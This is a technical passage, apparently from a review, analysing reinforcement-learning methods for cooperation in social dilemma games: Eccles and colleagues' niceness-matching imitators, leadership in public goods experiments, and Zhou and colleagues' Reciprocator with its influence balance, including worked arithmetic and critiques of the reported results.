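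Now suppose neither agent steals for another 20 steps, and the innovator's niceness recovers to −0.14. Taking a coin at that point would increase the gap from 0.14 to 0.86.

| | Innovator's niceness | Penalty if the imitator holds back | Penalty if it takes a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −1.16 | 1.34 | 0.03 |
| 20 steps later | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

The same theft lowers the penalty in the first case and raises it in the second. Both scores shrink at the same rate, so if nobody steals again, comparing them gives the same result at every later step.

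If the innovator's niceness is $-x$ and the imitator's is 0, the imitator's penalty is $x^2$ if it holds back and $(1-x)^2$ if it steals, so stealing reduces the penalty only when $x$ is above one half. In the example, the innovator's niceness crosses −0.5 after 8 steps. With the real memory factor of 0.95, a single theft keeps $x$ above one half for 13 steps. In this version of Coins, about one coin appears every 10 steps and only half of them are the innovator's colour, so the imitator will sometimes find nothing to take before retaliation stops reducing its penalty.

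### Scaling the penalty

Raw penalties differ enormously from game to game. In Coins the gaps are around 1. In Harvest each apple adds up to 3 to the hand-written score, so an agent that always picks from dense patches approaches a niceness of 60. One that always picks apples with two neighbours approaches 40, and the squared gap between them is 400. The program therefore rescales the penalty before adding it to the game reward:

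$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{game}} + c_{\text{im}}\,\frac{r_{\text{intrinsic}}}{\mu(r_{\text{intrinsic}})}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average intrinsic reward over a batch of recent experience, and $c_{\text{im}}$ is a weight that Eccles and colleagues tuned for each game. Taken literally, the formula has the wrong sign. The intrinsic reward is never positive, so its average is negative, and dividing the reward by that average would reward the imitator for failing to match its partner. The formula makes sense if $\mu$ is the average absolute value.

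Eccles and colleagues describe the weight as the penalty's share of the total absolute reward in each batch. With the sign corrected, though, the formula makes the penalty average $c_{\text{im}}$ points per step, regardless of the size of the rewards in the game. Most weights were 0.1, and the niceness network in Coins used 0.02, but Harvest with the hand-written score used 3.0, which cannot be a share because it exceeds 1. An agent eats at most one apple per step, so the imitators' training in that experiment must have depended far more on matching than on apples.

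Dividing by the average also keeps the penalty from fading as the imitator gets better at matching. The unprovoked theft in the second row of the table adds 0.72 to the penalty immediately and about 3.6 in total as the gap slowly closes, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. With a weight of 0.1 and an average squared gap of 0.5 in the batch, the scaling multiplies this total by 0.2. The theft then lowers the imitator's reward by 0.7, which is less than the one point it gets for the coin. If the agents have been matching closely and the average squared gap is only 0.1, the multiplier is 1 and the theft lowers the reward by 3.6. Restraint should therefore be harder to learn early in training, when gaps are wide, and easier to maintain later.

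### Keeping the imitator close to the innovator

The penalty works in the same way whether the niceness score is hand-written or comes from the niceness network. With the network, though, the imitator also needs the extra training penalty that discourages actions the innovator rarely takes. To calculate it, Eccles and colleagues have the network estimate the innovator's policy as well, and they add this term to the imitator's training loss:

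$$L = c_{\text{KL}} \sum_a \pi_{\text{im}}(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{im}}(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_{\text{inv}}(a \mid s)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is asymmetric, which is useful here. Suppose there are two actions, and the imitator takes one of them half the time while the innovator takes it once in a hundred. The divergence is 1.61. If the two swap probabilities, it is 0.64. The imitator is therefore penalized less for leaving out some of what the innovator does than for doing things the innovator hardly ever does.

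The weight $c_{\text{KL}}$ was 0.03 in Coins and 0.1 in the other two games. Imitators that match a hand-written score don't use the KL term. A probable drawback of the term is that it discourages imitators from retaliating when a mostly cooperative innovator defects, because retaliation requires an action that the innovator seldom takes.

Copying the innovator's policy differs from reciprocating. An agent that has learned over many episodes to act as the innovator usually acts will do so whatever the innovator does in the current episode. The innovator then gains nothing within the episode by behaving better, so it gets no reward signal from which to learn to do so.

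### How alike the two agents must be

The niceness network treats the two agents as interchangeable, so Eccles and colleagues rule out using it in games between unequal players. They suggest that indirect reciprocity, where agents help those who have helped others, may be a better basis for cooperation in those games.

It's less clear how much of this symmetry the method needs. Morri and colleagues' agent similarly switches viewpoint, using its own $Q$ to estimate how its actions affect its partner. They require only that both players have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same order. In one of their Prisoner's Dilemma tests, one player received 4 points for exploiting its partner, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, while the other received 9, 7, −2 and −4 for the same outcomes. Two copies of the agent still learned to cooperate reliably.

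However, their agent only has to identify which of its actions would help, while an imitator has to compare how much actions help or harm. Suppose the innovator lost 4 points whenever one of its coins was stolen, and the imitator lost 2. The network learns how much thefts hurt the imitator, so it would score both agents' thefts alike. The imitator would then repay one theft with one theft and do twice the harm, which might still deter the innovator. Matching would fail if the agents could not do the same things. For example, if only the innovator could clean the river, the imitator would have no way to match that help.

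### Results in the three games

In Coins, Eccles and colleagues trained one innovator with one imitator and compared them with two selfish learners. With either kind of niceness score, the mixed pair earned more in total than the selfish pair, and owners collected a larger share of their own coins. The imitator collected coins in a similar pattern to the innovator throughout training, and both became more cooperative.

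Neither version reached full cooperation, which a planning method by Lerer and Peysakhovich had nearly achieved in the same kind of game. Eccles and colleagues attribute this to the discounted sum of past conduct, which produces a graded and somewhat delayed response. The innovator finds this less clear, and so harder to learn from, than a sharp switch between cooperating and defecting. They suggest matching the highest and lowest niceness of the recent past instead, but did not test this. The short retaliation window in the worked example is consistent with their explanation.

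In Cleanup, one innovator played with four imitators, and the baseline was a group of five selfish learners. The program compared each imitator only with the innovator. Groups with imitators earned far more reward and cleaned far more of the river than selfish groups. Imitators that used the niceness network came close to those that used the hand-written score, although they had to learn during training that cleaning was helpful. In a typical episode, the innovator goes to the river from time to time, several imitators join it, and then they all eat the apples that grow.

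Players in these groups also cleaned in roughly equal amounts. Four agents that cleaned no matter what would also raise the group's return, but an innovator among them would do best by staying in the field and eating. The innovator's continued cleaning is therefore good evidence that the imitators' cleaning depends on its own.

Eccles and colleagues note that the policies with the highest total return in this game have some agents cleaning while others eat, since walking back and forth between the two tasks wastes time. A matching penalty discourages this division of labour, because an imitator that specialises in eating falls behind in niceness when its innovator specialises in cleaning.

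In Harvest, with the same five-player design, returns and sustainability at first fell in the groups with imitators, just as they did in the selfish groups. They rose again in the groups with imitators once the niceness network had learned to recognise sustainable picking and the imitators had begun to match it. By the end, the innovator took a path through the apples that let them regrow, and the imitators tried to do the same.

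Even so, the trained groups came fairly close to using up the apples. Eccles and colleagues suggest that when apples are scarce, each one an agent takes affects the others more, so the network has a clearer signal to learn from. If they are right, a group may need to nearly run out of apples before its members can tell who is being considerate.

The hand-written score did better than the network in Harvest, with a quicker recovery, a higher return and more sustainable picking. Eccles and colleagues stopped the runs with the hand-written score once they were consistently ahead, to save computing time, so their final performance is unknown. The weight on the penalty was 3.0 with the hand-written score and 0.1 with the network, so some of the advantage may come from the stronger penalty rather than the better score.

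*The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), the short conference version of the work, reports that in every game, all the agents in groups with imitators, including the innovator, did better than selfish learners.

### Who influences whom

Higher returns could come from agents that have simply become less greedy. To check that the imitators were responding to the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained a second kind of network on recordings of Cleanup. It is a graph network, which represents every agent, apple and patch of waste as a point and links each point to every other. The network learns to predict what each agent will do next. Along each link it keeps a list of numbers, and the overall size of that list indicates how much information about one agent helps to predict another. The average sizes were:

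| Group | Innovator to imitator | Imitator to innovator | Imitator to imitator | Selfish learner to selfish learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learners only | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| Imitators with hand-written score | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | – |
| Imitators with niceness network | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |

The strongest influence in each mixed group runs from the innovator to the imitators. With the hand-written score, it is more than three times the figure for selfish learners, a difference that is hard to dismiss. With the niceness network, it is only 0.35, against 0.27 for selfish learners. Comparisons within a row are safer because each row comes from a separately trained network. Within the niceness network's row, the innovator still influences the imitators about 1.7 times as much as they influence it. The learned version seems to produce followers, but the innovator influences them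 much less than it does with the hand-written score.

The measure also doesn't show whether the response is reciprocal, since an imitator that followed the innovator just to stay near it would score highly too. The evidence for reciprocity is stronger when this measure is combined with the equal amounts of cleaning.

The imitators influence the innovator about as much as selfish learners influence one another, or slightly less. The innovator has apparently learned to go to the river for the reward without first checking whether anyone else is cleaning, so it leads the imitators but doesn't reciprocate their cooperation.

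### Taking parts away

Eccles and colleagues then removed parts of the niceness-network imitator in Cleanup. Groups did no better than selfish learners when the imitator kept only the term that holds its policy near the innovator's. With only the matching penalty, some groups learned to cooperate, depending on the random starting point, so matching niceness is the part that solves the dilemma.

In a last experiment, Eccles and colleagues removed the imitators. They took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators, put several copies of it in the river and field together, and let them go on learning. Cleaning and returns soon fell as the copies became more selfish. The innovator had learned only that cleaning was followed by more apples, not to value cleaning for its own sake. Once no other agent matched its cleaning, the extra apples stopped following, and the copies learned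 to clean less.

So the imitators have to stay for as long as the innovator keeps learning. An innovator with fixed policies would presumably carry on cleaning even among strangers, so how it would fare with them is a separate question.

### Leadership by one player

With four imitators and one innovator, the innovator's conduct sets the standard for the whole group. Eccles and colleagues compare this to leadership, and economists have studied a close parallel in people using public goods games. Each member of a group decides how much of a sum of money to keep and how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally. In the version with a leader, one member contributes first and the rest see the amount before choosing their own.

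*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled the raw data of 14 such experiments, all with leaders chosen at random. Groups with a leader contributed 51% of their money on average, and groups without one contributed 38%. After adjusting for differences between the experiments, the gap was about 11 percentage points. Contributions shrank over time in both kinds of group, but groups with a leader kept contributing more.

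Their model also shows why a selfish leader might contribute. Say each unit in the pot returns $q$ to each of $N$ members, with $q$ below 1, so that contributing loses money if nobody follows. If a share $x$ of the followers are free riders and the rest copy the leader, the leader gets back $q$ from its own unit and $q(N-1)(1-x)$ from the others'. Counting only its own money, it gains by contributing when

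$$x < \frac{qN - 1}{q(N-1)} .$$

With five members and $q = 0.4$, the limit is 62.5%, so two loyal followers out of four are enough. An innovator with four imitators has the most favourable position this model allows, because the training program has made every other player a follower.

Human followers match their leaders less closely than the imitators' penalty requires. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, a follower gave about 0.7 units more for each extra unit the leader gave. Leaders contributed 60% of their money and followers 48%, so leaders earned less than their followers. Another meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), found that followers contributed 79% as much as leaders, and that leaders usually did no worse than the average member of a leaderless group. The imitators in Cleanup and Harvest kept returns and contributions fairly equal, as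 expected of followers that lose reward for lagging behind.

Relying on one innovator is risky because imitators match harmful behavior as readily as helpful behavior. If the innovator never learns to clean, all five players earn little reward. The early slump in Harvest, when every player was overharvesting, shows that matching doesn't protect the group until the innovator learns a better strategy.

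All the five-player experiments had four imitators. With one imitator and four innovators instead, each innovator's good conduct could win over only one follower, which would have to choose whom to match. A related mathematical result concerns zero-determinant strategies, which let one player of a repeated game force a fixed relationship between the players' average payoffs. According to *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, this power is more limited in public goods games than in two-player games and weakens as the group grows. Eisenkopf and Kölpin likewise found that followers track their leader less closely in larger groups, although they studied few large groups.

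### When everyone matches everyone

Eccles and colleagues suggest training several imitators to match one another as a next step. They call this conformity and think it may be closer to how people behave in public goods games. Every player would then be trained to match the others, and the squared penalty looks badly suited to that.

Suppose each unit of niceness costs an agent $e$ in game reward, for instance in apples missed while cleaning, and the penalty has strength $k$. An agent that takes the group's average niceness $\bar N$ as given minimises

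$$k\,(N - \bar N)^2 + eN, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N = \bar N - \frac{e}{2k}.$$

The agent ends up slightly less nice than the average, because a squared penalty is almost flat near zero and barely punishes small shortfalls. If a separate innovator sets its level independently, the imitators settle slightly below that level and decline no further. If everyone follows the average, the average drops, and everyone then falls short of the lower average. Scaling the penalty by its recent average would slow this decline, because $k$ grows as the gaps get smaller.

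Agents also have some incentive to clean more, because doing so raises the average and the others follow. But this incentive is much weaker than an innovator's. When an innovator does one extra unit of cleaning, each of its four imitators must do one extra unit to match it. In a group of five where everyone matches the average, one extra unit raises the average by a fifth of a unit, so each of the others initially needs to do only a fifth of a unit more.

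People in leaderless groups do show such a slide. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, asked 140 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. They classed 55% as conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% as free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. The students also played ten rounds in groups of four, with new partners each time, and contributions fell in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the fall to partial matching, meaning that most people want to give somewhat less than the others. Their simulations show a decline even with no free riders in the group. If every member gives 90% of the previous round's average, contributions fall to 35% of their starting level after ten rounds. Partial matching may not be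 the whole explanation, because a model in which contributions mainly follow their own past values fits the same data about as well.

The closest test with learning agents avoids the slide by changing the shape of the penalty. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, trained groups of five in Cleanup with no innovator. Every agent received

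$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = -\alpha \max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},\, 0) - \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar c,\, 0),$$

where $c_{\text{self}}$ is a fading count of the agent's own cleaning and $\bar c$ is the group's average. The weights varied a little from agent to agent, with $\alpha$ around 2.7 and $\beta$ around 0.18. Falling below the average therefore cost 15 times as much as rising above it by the same amount. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues present this as a motive to keep up a good reputation, following an earlier version of the model by McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. It also counts as a reciprocity reward, because the same act of cleaning reduces the penalty when the others have cleaned more and adds to it when they have cleaned less.

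Two features of this penalty work against a slide. It is straight-sided and not curved, so even a tiny shortfall costs 2.7 per unit, and an agent has no reason to drift below the average unless cleaning costs it more than that. It is also lopsided, which matters when an agent is unsure what the average will turn out to be. Going by the penalty alone, the best contribution is the one that the average has a probability of

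$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{2.7}{2.88} \approx 0.94$$

of not exceeding. Each agent does best to aim well above the likely average, and if all of them do, the average rises until the apples they miss outweigh the penalty they avoid. Under a squared penalty, an unsure agent would simply aim for the expected average.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues trained 120 agents in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, agents received accurate figures for everyone's recent cleaning. In the anonymous condition, the program added heavy noise to those figures. Groups cleaned more and earned more in the identifiable condition. The intrinsic reward ended up small compared with the reward from apples, so the agents were not cleaning just to avoid the penalty. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues think the intrinsic reward mainly nudges the group toward discovering cleaning during learning.

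They also had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. Each group played seven rounds in which players had different colours and everyone's recent cleaning was displayed, and seven rounds with neither. Like the agents, people cleaned more and earned more when they could tell who was doing what. Both the people and the agents shared the work by taking turns at the river, and groups that took turns more consistently earned more. Neither divided the river into territories, which would also have worked. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that turns are easier to discover because a player who sees a cleaner come back from the river soon sees fewer apples, whereas five agents exploring at random will almost never keep to separate stretches of water. The innovator and its imitators, by contrast, went to the river together, which fits the difference between the two rewards. Going together keeps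 an imitator level with one particular player at every moment, while an agent that matches a group average can let others clean for a while and then catch up.

This is good evidence that a whole group can learn to cooperate by matching. It doesn't show that the original imitators could do it without an innovator, because too many other things differ: the penalty is lopsided, the measure of cleaning is hand-written, and the agents' networks receive the cleaning figures directly instead of working them out from what the agents see. Noise in the anonymous condition also affects both what an agent knows and the penalty it receives, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

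Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that anonymity would make no difference to Eccles and colleagues' imitator agents, because an imitator responds only to how nice the others are, not who they are. That would hold for imitators that match a group average. But in the original five-player games, each imitator matches one particular player, the innovator. An imitator that couldn't distinguish the innovator from the three other imitators couldn't tell which player to follow to the river.

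## Paying an agent to return help and harm

Matching works best when both players can take the same actions with the same effects. Zhou and colleagues instead let the agent reciprocate in any form the game allows. Their Reciprocator keeps a running account of how much its partner has helped or harmed it, and earns a reward for returning help with help and harm with harm. It measures both by value influence, the effect of an act on the other player's expected return compared with the actor's usual play.

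### The influence balance

Let $u_t$ be the partner's value influence on the Reciprocator at step $t$, and $v_t$ the Reciprocator's value influence on the partner. The *influence balance* is the previous balance, plus the influence received, minus the influence given:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + u_t - v_t .$$

The reward is the previous balance times the effect of the present act on the partner:

$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = B_{t-1}\, v_t .$$

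Suppose the balance is +2, so the partner has done more good than it has received, and the partner's own moves have no effect. An act worth +0.5 to the partner earns the Reciprocator $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$ and lowers the balance to 1.5. Repeating the act three times earns 0.75, 0.5 and then 0.25, which brings the balance to zero.

If the balance is −2, an act that harms the partner by 0.5 also gives the Reciprocator a reward of 1.0, because −2 × −0.5 = 1.0, and it moves the balance to −1.5. Helping the partner by 0.5 instead would give the Reciprocator a reward of −1.0.

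The formula gives more reward for returning help in one large act than in several small ones. At a balance of +2, four acts worth +0.5 each earn 2.5 in total, while a single act worth +2 earns 4, and both bring the balance to zero. The formula also doesn't discourage returning too much help. At the same starting balance, an act worth +3 earns 6 and leaves the balance at −1, where the formula starts to reward harm.

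Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent for Coins that keeps a running total of how much its partner has gained by not cooperating. Zhou and colleagues adapted this idea for the Reciprocator, whose total instead measures how the partner's moves have affected the Reciprocator, minus the help or harm it has already returned. Without that subtraction, a single offence could justify punishment for the rest of the episode.

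The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the subtraction ends a quarrel. Take two Reciprocators, A and B, that normally always cooperate, and count only the effects on the current round. Cooperating is then their usual play and has an influence of 0, while defecting has an influence of −2. Suppose A defects once:

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's balance afterwards | B's balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
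| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | +2 | −2 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |

In round 2, B earns a reciprocal reward of $(-2) \times (-2) = 4$ for retaliating, and the retaliation settles both accounts. Two tit-for-tat players would do worse after the same slip, because each would copy the other's last move and they would take turns defecting indefinitely.

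A's balance rises to +2 in round 1 because harming a partner adds to what the Reciprocator owes that partner. The agent can therefore collect a reward for doing harm and making up for it, even if its partner does nothing. If the balance starts at zero, an act worth −1 neither earns nor loses reciprocal reward, but it raises the balance to 1. An act worth +1 then earns 1. The moving baseline limits this, because a regular pattern of harm and amends becomes the agent's usual play and stops counting as influence.

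These examples use the formula as published. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Reciprocator for a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. The published formula failed their Prisoner's Dilemma check in all eight runs, while the released code passed in all eight. The code must differ from the formula in some way that matters, so the arithmetic here may not describe exactly how the successful agents trained.

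### How this differs from matching

An imitator loses reward at every step while there is a gap between its niceness and its partner's, even when it has no way to close it. A Reciprocator gains or loses reward only when it affects its partner, so if its partner has stolen a coin and there is nothing to take in return, it loses nothing by waiting.

The Reciprocator's balance also doesn't fade the way niceness scores do. A negative balance lasts until the agent retaliates or its partner makes up for the harm.

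Because the account records effects on returns, an agent can repay one kind of help with another. In Cleanup, a player unable to clean could in principle repay a cleaner by leaving it more apples, which would not count in a score based on cleaning. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this kind of exchange. In both of their games, the players have the same moves and symmetric payoffs.

Neither reward favors mutual help over mutual harm. If two players harm each other equally, their niceness scores match and their influence balances stay at zero. Any preference for cooperation must come from the game reward, once each agent has learned that its partner will respond in kind.

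### Influence without help or harm

Some rewards for influence have nothing to do with reciprocity. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what other agents do:

$$c = \sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a, s_j)\;\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

Here $p(a_j \mid a, s_j)$ is the probability of each action by agent $j$, given the influencer's action $a$. The second distribution averages over the actions the influencer might have taken instead. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used to keep an imitator's policy near the innovator's.

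A divergence is never negative, so this reward doesn't distinguish help from harm. Suppose a partner would on average cooperate half the time. An act that raises its chance of cooperating to 90% earns 0.37, and so does an act that lowers it to 10%. The reward also doesn't depend on how the partner has treated the influencer, so it isn't a reciprocity reward.

An influence reward can still produce cooperation. In Cleanup and Harvest, groups with influence-rewarded agents earned significantly more than groups of standard agents. They also earned more than groups whose members could see each other's actions but got no influence reward. In one Cleanup group, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. A nearby agent could tell from the influencer's movements when there was an apple outside its own field of view, and it changed its plans accordingly.

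Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that this is less of a problem when agents influence each other through messages, because a listener trained only on its own game reward can ignore messages that don't help it. Their reward has a practical advantage over the Reciprocator's in that an agent can estimate it by learning to predict other agents' actions, without seeing anyone else's rewards.

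### The training loop

An ordinary learner maximises its reward within an episode. Teaching a partner to cooperate pays off only after the partner has updated its policy, which may be many episodes later, so the learner gets no immediate signal that the teaching was worthwhile. The reciprocal reward provides a signal at once. A Reciprocator trains as follows:

1. The agents play an episode. The program stores the Reciprocator's own experience in one memory, and all players' actions and rewards in another.
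2. Every few episodes, the program retrains the influence estimates on the second memory, which also holds earlier episodes.
3. The program computes the balance and the reciprocal reward for each step of the episode, multiplies the reward by a fixed weight, and adds it to the game reward.
4. The Reciprocator updates its policy on this total, using a standard method called proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much the policy changes in one update. The program then empties the first memory.

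The Reciprocator doesn't need information about how its partner learns, unlike Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced. LOLA predicts the partner's next learning step and calculates how to change it, so it needs the partner's policy parameters, or a model of them, and an assumption about the partner's learning rule.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for updating the influence baseline slowly. If the baseline changed along with the policy, the reward function would keep changing during training, and the training method would have to account for how each policy change alters it. If the baseline is fixed between updates, standard methods can treat the reward function as given.

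A baseline that changes slowly also keeps a partner from quickly making harm count as normal. Suppose a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma has cooperated half the time and now starts to defect constantly. Each defection has an influence of −1 when measured against the old baseline, so the balance falls and the Reciprocator earns reward for retaliating.

How much protection this gives depends on the settings, some of which are not very slow. In Coins, the program updated the influence estimates after every episode, using the last four. A partner that stole throughout four episodes would therefore have replaced all the earlier data, although the networks might take longer to adjust. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with sampled play, the program updated the estimates every third episode, using only the latest one.

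### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Zhou and colleagues first used a version in which the program calculates the agents' expected scores exactly and each agent follows the gradient. They played the Reciprocator against a selfish learner, LOLA and two methods that learn from many training runs. M-MAML learns a good starting policy. M-FOS, short for Model-Free Opponent Shaping, learns how to change its policy from one episode to the next so as to steer a learning partner. The scores are average points per round:

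| Partner | Reciprocator's score | Partner's score against the Reciprocator | Selfish learner's score against the same partner | Partner's score against the selfish learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.03 |
| Selfish learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 | −1.30 |
| M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.28 | −1.25 |
| M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 | −0.65 |

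Constant mutual cooperation would give each agent −1. The Reciprocator came close to that score with every partner, and its score never differed from its partner's by more than 0.08. A selfish learner got −1.06 when paired with a Reciprocator, compared with −1.98 when paired with another selfish learner.

We can also calculate how often each player cooperated from the scores. With these payoffs, an agent that cooperates in a share $x$ of rounds against a partner that cooperates in a share $y$ averages $-2 - x + 2y$ per round. Solving the two players' equations together shows that the Reciprocator cooperated in about 95% of rounds and the selfish learner in about 96%. The Reciprocator was therefore not making its partner cooperate in order to exploit that partner.

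M-FOS exploited the selfish learner. Their scores of −0.65 for M-FOS and −1.88 for the selfish learner imply that the selfish learner cooperated in 94% of rounds and M-FOS in only 53%. Against the Reciprocator, M-FOS gained only a small advantage, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. These scores correspond to cooperation in 97% of rounds by M-FOS and 99% by the Reciprocator. M-FOS also had far more resources during training, including thousands of parallel runs and partners that the program could reset to a fresh starting policy.

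The Reciprocator's even-handedness lowers its score. Against the selfish learner, it scored 0.38 less per round than M-FOS did. This is a weakness if the designer wants an agent that scores as high as possible, but not if the designer wants one whose results are acceptable to both players.

### Cycles of cooperation and exploitation

The second version is closer to ordinary training because the agents learn from sampled 32-round games instead of exact scores. The Reciprocator still got a selfish learner to cooperate, but its own cooperation rose and fell repeatedly during training.

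The size of the rewards helps to explain why. The reciprocal reward had a weight of 5 in this game. Counting only the current round, cooperating always gives the partner 2 more points than defecting does. At a balance of $B$, cooperating therefore earns the Reciprocator $5 \times 2 \times B = 10B$ more reciprocal reward than defecting, but 1 fewer game point. The Reciprocator gains by cooperating if the balance is above 0.1, and by defecting if it is lower.

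Early in training, both agents' moves are hard to predict, and the balance swings widely. If both cooperate about half the time, cooperation has an influence of +1 and defection −1. If the balance starts at zero and the partner cooperates while the Reciprocator defects, the balance rises to 2, and cooperating next is worth 19 points more than defecting. When the roles are reversed, defecting next is worth 21 points more. Zhou and colleagues report that the Reciprocator first learns a cooperative form of tit-for-tat, and the selfish learner responds by cooperating more.

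Once the selfish learner cooperates 99% of the time, each cooperative move has an influence of only 0.02. If the Reciprocator is just as predictable, it gives back as much influence as it receives, and the balance stays too close to zero to outweigh the point it gains in the game by defecting. The Reciprocator then acts much like a selfish learner and begins to exploit its partner.

The reciprocal reward then returns once the Reciprocator exploits its partner. Its defections break from its usual cooperation, so they have a strong negative influence and raise what it owes. At a balance of +2, defecting again earns 20 points less reciprocal reward than cooperating. The exploited partner also starts to defect more often, which makes its moves less predictable and increases their influence. According to Zhou and colleagues, these two effects push the Reciprocator back toward cooperation, which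 positive reciprocal rewards then reinforce.

The reciprocal reward has been observed to follow the rate at which cooperation is changing, not its level. A lagging baseline would help explain this, because value influence measures how far a player has moved from its recent habits.

Zhou and colleagues see some benefit in the fading reward, since it lets the Reciprocator stop spending effort on a partner whose policy no longer changes. But the reward fades whether that partner reliably cooperates or persistently defects. The cycles show that the Reciprocator hasn't learned to value its partner's cooperation and will start to exploit a partner that reliably cooperates.

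### Results in Coins

In Coins, a selfish learner trained alongside a Reciprocator learned to prefer coins of its own colour about as strongly as one trained alongside M-FOS. The learner and the Reciprocator both earned positive scores and kept collecting coins at close to the best possible pace, whereas M-FOS got its partner to pick up far fewer coins. A partner that collects hardly any coins takes few of the other agent's, but it also earns little, so the Reciprocator's result is a better example of cooperation.

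The Reciprocator also needed a sixteenth as much training as M-FOS, 32,000 steps compared with 512,000. The ratio is more informative than the totals, which must count simultaneous steps across a batch of parallel games as one, because the Reciprocator's memory of four episodes alone holds 262,144 steps.

Two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect their own coins and averaged about 8 points per 32 steps. Without first training against copies of themselves, they did much better than two M-FOS agents. Zhou and colleagues also compare their result with the score of about 2 points for LOLA agents that have to model their opponents. That score comes from earlier experiments by Foerster and colleagues, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

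### Do two Reciprocators still face a dilemma?

Zhou and colleagues object to this last result because a large enough reciprocal reward might outweigh the game reward and turn Coins into a fully cooperative game. Two agents that succeed at such a game haven't overcome a social dilemma, because the added reward has removed it.

When two Reciprocators trained together, the reciprocal reward they received in each episode quickly fell to a negligible share of their total reward. By the end of training, they were earning almost all their reward from coins.

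This reply is weaker than it looks, because the reciprocal reward tends to average out to zero whatever its effect on behaviour. An agent's choice of move can't change the balance it already has, and with an up-to-date baseline the influences of its possible moves average to zero. The expected reward at any step is therefore

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, B_{t-1}\, v_t(a) \;=\; B_{t-1} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, v_t(a) \;=\; 0 .$$

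The reward can strongly affect learning even when it averages zero, because training favours moves that earn more than the agent's average. When the balance is positive, helpful moves earn more than that average and harmful ones earn less. As the agents' policies settle and the baseline adjusts to them, the recorded total should shrink whether or not the reward has changed the game.

The two Reciprocators in the earlier table illustrate the problem. While both cooperate, neither receives any reciprocal reward. If A defects, it gains 1 game point, but B then earns 20 points of weighted reciprocal reward for retaliating, and the retaliation takes 2 game points from A. A therefore does better to keep cooperating. The reciprocal reward deters defection even though neither agent collects any of it, so the total collected doesn't show its effect.

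The objection is right that the reward changes the game between two Reciprocators, but it doesn't make the game fully cooperative. Agents that share a group reward are rewarded when the group does well, however their partners behave. A Reciprocator with a negative balance is instead rewarded for doing harm, so it can still punish an agent that exploits it.

The objection is much weaker when the partner is a selfish learner, because that partner's reward is unchanged and it still gains by stealing when it goes unpunished. Its move toward cooperation is the best evidence that Reciprocators can solve a dilemma. For pairs of Reciprocators, a more informative test would be to switch off the reciprocal reward after training and let both agents keep learning, much as Eccles and colleagues did when they removed the imitators. The cycles in the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest that cooperation would not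 last.

### What the method requires

Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full state of the game, all actions and all rewards. This assumption is mild in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, because anyone who knows the rules can work out a player's points from its moves. It is a stronger assumption when players have private goals or see only part of the game. Morri and colleagues argue that access to other agents' rewards is often unrealistic and adds cooperation to the setting, since the agents are already sharing information that selfish players might withhold.

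The weight on the reciprocal reward is also set by hand, at 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Coins. An agent that takes its partner's coin gains 1 point and the partner loses 2, so with a weight of 1, the immediate rewards favour restraint only when the balance is above 0.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is 0.1. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that hand-picked weights can be a poor compromise between teaching a partner and earning points now. They propose adjusting the weight automatically, based on whether reciprocating has improved the partner's behaviour over several episodes.

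Both of their games are simple, and they tested only two players at a time. The formula extends to larger groups, because a Reciprocator can keep a separate balance for each partner, but it can't always direct its response at one of them, which is why Morri and colleagues restrict their own method to two players. In Cleanup, for instance, cleaning the river helps every player. If a Reciprocator added up its rewards for all its partners, it would earn reward for cleaning because that repays those who had helped, and lose reward because it also helps those who had not.

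## Inequity aversion: comparing incomes instead of deeds

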